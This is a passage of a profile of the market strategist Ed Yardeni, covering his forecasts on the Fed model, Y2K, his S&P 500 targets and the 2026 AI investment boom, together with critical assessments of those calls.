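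In July 1997 the yield was close to 6 percent and stocks cost more than 19 times forward earnings. Yardeni put the fair multiple at about 16, which made the market almost 20 percent overvalued. This could be corrected without a fall in prices if earnings rose by 20 percent, or if the yield dropped to 5.3 percent, at which 19 times earnings would be fair.

The Fed model leaves out risk and growth. A standard formula for a stock's value starts with the bond yield, adds an extra return for risk, subtracts the growth rate of dividends, and divides the next dividend by the result. This reduces to the Fed model only if companies pay out everything they earn, profits never grow and investors want no extra return for taking risk. Yardeni (1999) tried to fix the model by adding a measure of expected earnings growth and using the gap between corporate and Treasury bond yields as a measure of risk.

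In 2003 the fund manager Cliff Asness criticized the model for a different reason, that it compares a real quantity with a nominal one. Suppose expected inflation rises by two percentage points and lifts the bond yield from 4 to 6 percent. The bond's payments are fixed, so buyers need the higher yield just to stay even. Companies can raise their prices, so their profits should also grow about two points faster. The model leaves out that extra growth and cuts the fair price by a third, from 25 to 16.7 times earnings, although nothing real has changed. Asness thought investors did price stocks this way, but by mistake. If so, the model could describe how the market priced stocks without measuring what they were worth.

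The model has a poor record even as a description of prices. It fitted American prices from 1921 to 1928 and from 1987 to 2000, but not over longer periods, and one study of 20 countries found the pattern in only two. In a 2018 test by Ned Davis Research, the model explained 0.5 percent of the variation in subsequent ten-year stock returns, while the price-to-earnings ratio alone explained 56 percent.

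Yardeni concluded in April 2014 that the model had stopped being useful at about the time he found it. It did show that stocks were overvalued in the late 1990s, but after that it showed them as undervalued year after year and gave no signal to sell in 2007 or 2008. In a more recent Yardeni QuickTakes article, *Is The Fed's Stock Valuation Model Working Again?*, he suggested that it might be starting to work again now that the Fed no longer held yields down by buying bonds.

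### The recession that Y2K did not cause

By mid-1997 Yardeni's optimism had become common, and he started to look for what could go wrong. In *New Era Recession?* (Yardeni, 1997), dated July 14, he put the chance of a worldwide recession in 2000 at 30 percent or more. His main worry became the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K, in which older software that stored years as two digits could read 2000 as 1900.

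He expected most companies to fix their systems in time but worried about those that would not. If an important supplier failed, its customers would have to stop work even if their own computers ran perfectly, and those customers' own customers might then have to stop. Chips inside power stations, telephone exchanges and hospital equipment could also fail. The US government had so far repaired only 6 percent of its nearly 4,500 most important systems.

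Early in 1998 he doubled his odds of a recession from the year-2000 bug to 60 percent, according to American Banker's *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*. He now thought the recession could start in 1999 if banks refused to lend to companies that seemed likely to fail, and that it might be as bad as the one in 1973 and 1974. He also suggested studying a one-week world holiday so that computers would not be under a full load when the date changed. American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998) reported that in July he raised the odds to 70 percent and said American output could fall by 5 percent.

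He cut the odds to 45 percent by March 1999, citing progress on repairs, according to a news item forwarded in Hettinga (1999), *Y2K Prognosticators Cheering Up*. But in mid-December he still predicted that growth would drop steeply in the first half of 2000. John Koskinen, who ran the White House's Y2K program, said the consensus among economists was a cost of 0.2 or 0.3 percent of GDP, according to Everything Zoomer's *U.S. expert nixes Y2K recession* (2006). Investment Executive's *Economists are euphoric about prospects for 2000* (2000) reported that only one other economist forecast a contraction in a Wall Street Journal survey published in January 2000, and that he expected falling stocks to cause it.

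Almost nothing broke when the date changed to 2000. On January 3, Yardeni told clients and reporters on a conference call that a recession now looked unlikely and that he would say he had been wrong if the next few days went smoothly, according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely* (2000). The next day, he said on CNN that he had been wrong.

BusinessWeek defended him that week, arguing that his warnings might have helped prevent a disaster. He had drawn attention to the problem, and the companies in the S&P 500 had budgeted about $50 billion to fix it. But he had forecast that the repairs would not be enough, and he held to that forecast until two weeks before the date. The countries he had thought least prepared also came through well, and on the January 3 call he said the overseas economies had particularly impressed him. If countries that prepared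 less had no more trouble, the danger was probably smaller than he thought, with or without the warnings.

Yardeni had forecast that broken computers would stop production, but they did not. The 2001 recession, which lasted from March to November, was mild and started more than a year after the date he had warned about. He later said that he had been right about a recession "for the wrong reason". He argued that companies had spent so much on new computers before 2000 that they bought fewer afterward, which helped cause the recession. That may be true, and in August 1997 he had predicted that Y2K spending would lift technology profits.

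### 2008 and 2009

Yardeni was bullish again from 2003 to 2007, largely because of China's growth. He turned against financial stocks on June 25, 2007, well before the worst of the banking crisis. But he says he was not bearish enough on the market as a whole, because he did not expect the government to let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, as it did on September 15, 2008.

Lehman's failure explains only part of the miss. The recession had begun in December 2007, and the S&P 500 had already fallen about 20 percent from its peak by the Friday before Lehman went bankrupt. An investor who shared Yardeni's view of the banks but held other stocks would have lost heavily by then.

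He did better near the market's bottom. In the 2018 article, he says he correctly called the market lows of August 1982 and March 2009. The S&P 500 reached its lowest close of the downturn on March 9, 2009, and had more than quadrupled by early 2018. The article doesn't give the day of his 2009 call or his reasons for it, so the call is harder to judge than his Dow forecasts, which he published in dated studies.

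## What has he built and argued at Yardeni Research?

### The firm

Yardeni Research depends on income from subscriptions. Yardeni no longer works for a bank that earns fees from selling a company's shares and may not want its strategist to call them overpriced, but he does need to keep his subscribers.

The firm's first clients were mostly institutions that had read his work when he was on Wall Street. Individuals can now subscribe to Yardeni QuickTakes, the newsletter that published his notes on the 2026 bond sell-off. Free subscribers get one to three notes a week, while paying subscribers get five to eight, a weekly video and the archive. Only the opening of many notes is free to read. Yardeni advertises more than 26,000 subscribers, which seems to include free ones.

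A newsletter published several times a week gives its author a reason to keep saying something new, even when investors should do nothing. On the QuickTakes site, one customer praises the service for helping her time the market. But Yardeni told Morningstar in 2025 that stocks are a long-term investment, and that people who are good at calling market tops often forget to call bottoms.

He also speaks at events for companies that sell investments. Hamilton ETFs, a fund company, hosted him in Toronto in October 2026 and wrote up the talk in a sponsored post on Financial Independence Hub, *Ed Yardeni's market outlook* (2026).

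The firm advertises itself with a large library of charts on its website. Yardeni built the library with Debbie Johnson, whom he hired at EF Hutton in 1979. Mali Quintana, a colleague since 1980, runs the charting system. When a data supplier updates a series, software redraws every chart that uses it. The firm used to keep the charts on its own server, which often failed and sat mostly idle at night. In 2011 it began renting computing power from Amazon instead. In his autobiography, Yardeni cites the switch as a productivity gain that official statistics may miss.

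### "Current analysis" and the books

Yardeni calls his method "current analysis", which means working out where the economy stands from each new piece of data, quickly enough to help investors. He takes the phrase from Ben Bernanke, a former Fed chairman, who said that graduate schools do not teach it. Yardeni compares it to a jigsaw puzzle with no picture on the box, in which new pieces keep arriving and some don't belong.

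Yardeni gave up regressions after Yale because he came to think charts and simple accounting worked better for forecasting markets. He complained that nobody could see how EF Hutton's statistical model turned its inputs into forecasts. The spreadsheet that replaced it added up separate forecasts for each part of the economy's output, so anyone who disagreed with the total could trace the disagreement to a particular line.

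Official figures for factory productivity begin in 1987, so Yardeni made a rough series going back to 1952 by dividing an index of factory output by the number of factory workers. Productivity in that series did not grow in the five years through 2016, the worst stretch on record. He noticed that productivity tended to grow slowly when factories were adding little capacity. He concluded that American productivity had stalled because companies were building new factories in China, which joined the World Trade Organization in 2001.

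Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the explanation is less certain. Weak demand could have held back both capacity and productivity. Someone with hundreds of charts can also find a convincing coincidence about as easily as a graduate student trying combinations of variables. Yardeni guards against this by requiring an idea to predict new data as well as explain the old, which is a good rule if the predictions are precise enough to be proved wrong.

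*Predicting the Markets*, his autobiography, is his fullest account of the method, with more than 700 charts posted online. In it he advises investors to get the long-term trend right and treat setbacks as chances to buy. He followed it with *Fed Watching for Fun & Profit* (2020), about the central bank, and *In Praise of Profits!* (2021). The idea behind the last title already appears in the autobiography, where he argues that the hope of profit leads people to invent ways around scarcity and that falling prices pass the benefit to consumers. He writes there that economics is about "creating and spreading abundance". He also says he warns clients that he tends to be an optimist, which he puts down to a happy childhood.

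### The Roaring 2020s argument

In August 2020, Yardeni forecast that the decade would resemble the 1920s, which had also begun with a pandemic and a recession. He expected new technology to spread quickly and raise labor productivity, which would allow faster growth with less inflation and raise both real wages and profits. Yardeni (2026) restates this argument in *2028 Should Be A Good Year*.

If hourly pay rises 4 percent and productivity rises 1 percent, the labor cost of each unit of output rises about 3 percent. Companies have to raise prices by roughly that much to protect their margins, which leaves workers about 1 percent better off. If productivity rises 3 percent instead, the labor cost per unit rises only about 1 percent. Companies can then raise prices by 2 percent and widen their margins, while workers still end up about 2 percent better off.

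Productivity growth can benefit both sides, but it does not determine how they divide the gain. Most of it may go to profits if workers have little bargaining power, or to customers if companies compete hard.

The forecast was less of a change for Yardeni than it seemed in 2020, because he had been arguing for years that productivity growth would revive. His main opponent was again Robert Gordon, the critic of the 1990s productivity boom. Gordon argued in 2012 that the rise in living standards from the inventions of the past 250 years might have been a one-time event. He said smartphones could not raise productivity as much as electric light, cars and indoor plumbing had. He expected output per person to grow at no more than half the 2 percent average rate of 1891 to 2007.

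Yardeni replied that cheap energy and cheap robots would revive American manufacturing, and that poorer countries still had a lot of catching up to do, which would increase trade. He also expected the young workers replacing retired baby boomers to become more productive with experience, as he thought the boomers had.

He found more support in a 2017 study by Michael Mandel and Bret Swanson. They estimated that "physical industries" such as health care, transportation and manufacturing employed 75 percent of private-sector workers but made only 30 percent of private investment in information technology. If most of the economy had barely begun to use the technology, most of the gains could still be ahead. The figures also fit Gordon's view, since companies may have invested little because they saw little benefit.

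### Why he expected no recession in 2022 and 2023

The first serious test came when the Fed raised interest rates from near zero in early 2022 to about 5.5 percent in mid-2023. Increases that large had often ended in recession, but Yardeni expected the economy to keep growing, and it did.

In Toronto he explained why he thinks the economy has become less sensitive to interest rates. Many homeowners have paid off their mortgages or locked in low rates, so an increase doesn't affect them. Retired baby boomers are spending out of record wealth, and higher rates give them more income from their savings. The caps on deposit interest rates that once made loans scarce when rates rose also ended long ago.

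He concedes that large government deficits helped too, and Financial Independence Hub calls this a weakness in his case. Deficits can keep people employed and spending for years without making them more productive. The absence of a recession therefore supports his view that the economy was resilient but gives little evidence of why it was.

It also did not protect shareholders in 2022, when stocks fell into a bear market. Earnings held up, but investors paid less for each dollar of earnings. Yardeni now uses that year to show how rising bond yields can hurt stocks in a growing economy.

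### Odds and targets

Yardeni also uses simple arithmetic to set his stock targets. He forecasts the S&P 500's earnings per share for the following year and multiplies that figure by the price he expects investors to pay per dollar of earnings. He changed his target for the end of 2026 three times.

| When he gave it | Target for end of 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7,700 | First target for the year |
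| May 2026 | 8,250 | Strong earnings |
| By August 2026 | 8,400 | Even stronger earnings |
| September 15, 2026 | 7,900 | Higher bond yields |

His 8,250 target was the highest among the analysts ThinkAdvisor (2026) mentioned. When he raised his target to 8,400, he also raised his earnings forecasts from $330 to $375 a share for 2026 and from $375 to $415 for 2027, according to *Yardeni将标普500指数目标位上调至华尔街最高 维持2029年一万点目标* on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻).

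By September he expected earnings of $425 for 2027. At 19.8 times earnings, that gave his target of about 8,400. He then lowered the multiple to 18.6 because bond yields had risen, which gave about 7,900, and moved the 8,400 target to mid-2027 (Yardeni, 2026, *Proceed With Caution*). His earnings forecast did not change, so the 500-point cut came entirely from a judgment about what investors would be willing to pay.

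Three days earlier he had lowered his odds for the Roaring 2020s from 80 to 70 percent and raised the odds of a bearish outcome from 20 to 30 percent. The war in the Middle East had flared up again, a drone attack had led Saudi Arabia to close a major pipeline, and oil cost more than $100 a barrel, according to *US MARKET CALL: Still Targeting 8400* (Yardeni, 2026). He feared that expensive oil would spread inflation and keep the Fed raising rates. He still expected no recession before 2030.

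He also kept his target of 10,000 for the end of 2029. He expects earnings of $500 a share in 2030, so to reach that target, investors would have to pay 20 times the following year's earnings. That is the top of the range of 17 to 20 that he used for the end of 2026. At 18.6 times, the index would reach only 9,300. Yardeni says that earnings, not rising valuations, have driven this bull market, and he calls this "FEMO", for "fabulous earnings momentum". But on his own earnings forecasts, the index would reach 10,000 only if valuations rose as well.

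Industry analysts expect earnings of $489 a share in 2028, compared with his forecast of $450. If they are right, the index could reach 10,000 sooner.

### From robots and jobs to the AI boom

Before 2020, Yardeni wrote about artificial intelligence mostly as something that might replace workers. In April 2013 he told clients about Baxter, an assembly-line robot. He thought machines like it would benefit every consumer by making factory goods far cheaper, but would put quite a few people out of work, especially in poorer countries that depended on cheap labor.

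In his autobiography, Yardeni extended the worry to educated workers. Many of them, he pointed out, are employed to eliminate other people's jobs, including jobs like their own. He thought inequality could worsen and that governments would have to tax the rich more to support the rest. He was doubtful about a robot tax, partly because nobody could say what a robot was. For example, a smart refrigerator that orders a restaurant's supplies might count as one. He also wrote that no one knew whether automation would reduce employment overall.

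In February 2026 he took a firmer position. Citrini Research had published a fictional memo set in 2028, in which AI raised productivity so much that it wrecked the economy. Software stocks fell nearly 5 percent that day. Yardeni rejected the scenario and still considered his 10,000 target possible, according to *Yardeni Pushes Back On Citrini's AI Apocalypse* (2026).

The two positions are compatible, since AI could eliminate many jobs without causing a collapse. But one step in the Roaring 2020s argument would fail if job losses were widespread. Output per hour could rise while people who had lost their jobs had less to spend, and companies would struggle to sell what they could now produce cheaply.

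By August he was advising investors not to rush into AI stocks. He told MarketWatch that everyone had "AI fatigue" and that it was hard to tell which companies would win, lose or fail, according to 许 (2026), in *"大多头"Ed Yardeni：现在别追AI股，有AI疲劳了*. He suggested that investors who wanted to own AI companies buy a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies that includes many of them, because the winners' gains would probably cover the losers' losses. He preferred companies that would use AI, such as banks and health care firms, and industrial companies that would help build the data centers.

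The advice held up well in November, when the S&P 500's technology stocks fell 9.7 percent and an index of chipmakers fell 11.7 percent. The broad Nasdaq index lost only 3.8 percent.

His reasons for expecting the AI boom to last have changed more than his conclusion. In 2025 he said a collapse was unlikely because companies were paying for AI out of their own cash, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Ed Yardeni "S&P to reach 7700 next year"*. A year later many of them were raising outside money. Ma (2026) reported in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* that in one week of October 2026, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, Microsoft borrowed $25 billion and Elon Musk said SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion. Yardeni (2026) now described in *Is AI Useless?* a "potentially toxic trifecta" of high borrowing costs, uncertain returns and doubts about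 whether there was enough capital for everyone's plans.

He took new comfort from the bond market. Lenders were charging much more to weaker borrowers such as the data center company CoreWeave, but not to the strongest technology companies. He thought this would deflate the bubble without bursting it and doubted it would cause a recession. If some borrowers failed anyway, he expected the industry's leaders and their "protectors in the government" to clean up the mess (Yardeni, 2026, *US MARKET CALL: Yes, AI Is Too Big To Fail*). The failed investments would still not be worthwhile, even though a rescue might prevent a panic.

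Similarly, he thought electricity shortages and local opposition to data centers would slow construction and so reduce the risk of overbuilding. AI stocks fell around the world after Democrats won Congress on November 3 amid anger about data centers. Yardeni (2026), in *GLOBAL MARKETS CALL*, called the backlash "a speed bump, not a roadblock".

### The November sell-off

In May, Yardeni doubted that there would be another meaningful sell-off before year-end. By September he had dropped that view, and he advised caution and predicted chances to buy after the midterm elections. On the evening of November 5 he told readers that the day's plunge was the opportunity he had predicted, and six days later he published a note titled *Time To Sound The All Clear Signal?* (Yardeni, 2026).

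It was too early. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned. In *The AI Trade Is Dead, Long Live The AI Trade!*, Yardeni (2026) counted the resignation as another complication for an industry already short of chips, power and political support. The S&P 500 did not reach its low until November 20, when it was 11.6 percent below its October record.

Yardeni called the bottom the next day, a Saturday, and this time he was right. On Monday, stocks jumped on news that Huang was returning. By December 1 the index had gained 7.1 percent from its low, according to *Tug-of-War* (Yardeni, 2026), though it was still about 5 percent below the record. He thought the fundamentals had never justified so large a fall. The rebound fits that view, but it was partly a response to the news about Huang, which he could hardly have forecast from economic data.

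### Has AI raised productivity?

Yardeni says that productivity growth has increased since the decade began and that his forecast "has played out very well so far". But he made the forecast more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and he had many technologies in mind, including robots, cloud computing and 3D printing. Faster productivity growth would support his forecast, but it wouldn't show that AI was the cause.

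Share prices are weaker evidence because they reflect what investors expect. The S&P 500 can fall 10% in six weeks while workers produce as much per hour as before.

Yardeni's argument from earnings is harder to dismiss. At the peak of the internet bubble, investors paid 25 times forward earnings for the S&P 500 and about 55 times for technology stocks. In August 2026 they paid about 20 times for the index and 17 times for chipmakers, which Yardeni takes as a sign that this is not a repeat of 1999. He grants that any irrational exuberance is now in the analysts' earnings forecasts. That is a large concession, because a low multiple doesn't make a stock cheap if the earnings are inflated. If chipmakers' earnings fell by half and their share prices stayed the same, the shares would trade at 34 times earnings.

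AI can also raise profits before it makes anyone more productive. When a cloud company buys $10 billion of chips that it expects to use for five years, the chipmaker records the $10 billion as revenue at once, while the buyer records a cost of about $2 billion a year. For the first year or so, the two companies' combined profits rise even if the chips never earn anything. Some technology companies' reported profits have also included paper gains on their investments in other companies, although Yardeni puts earnings growth in the second quarter of 2026 at around 25 percent excluding those gains.

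Eventually the chips have to pay for themselves. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are on course to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion a year from 2027 through 2030, according to Ma, or about $4.8 trillion in all. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 percent a year, each $1 trillion has to bring in about $264 billion a year after running costs. By 2031 the five years of spending would need to earn almost $1.3 trillion a year. The required figure may be lower because buildings last longer than chips, but customers will pay this much only if AI saves or earns them more.

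The link between productivity and inflation looks weakest so far. Inflation was stubbornly high in the autumn of 2026. The war and the price of oil explain some of that, but the consulting firm Oxford Economics thinks AI construction is also raising inflation by driving up the price of chips and other components. The firm expects a slower buildout to ease inflation through the end of the decade. Building AI takes up workers, chips and power before using it produces any savings.

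Yardeni expects banks and health care companies to use AI to cut costs and increase revenue. Faster growth in output per hour in those industries would support his argument much more strongly than record profits at the companies that supply them. Gordon objected that the gains in the 1990s boom were mostly in making computers, and the same could be true of chips and data centers today.
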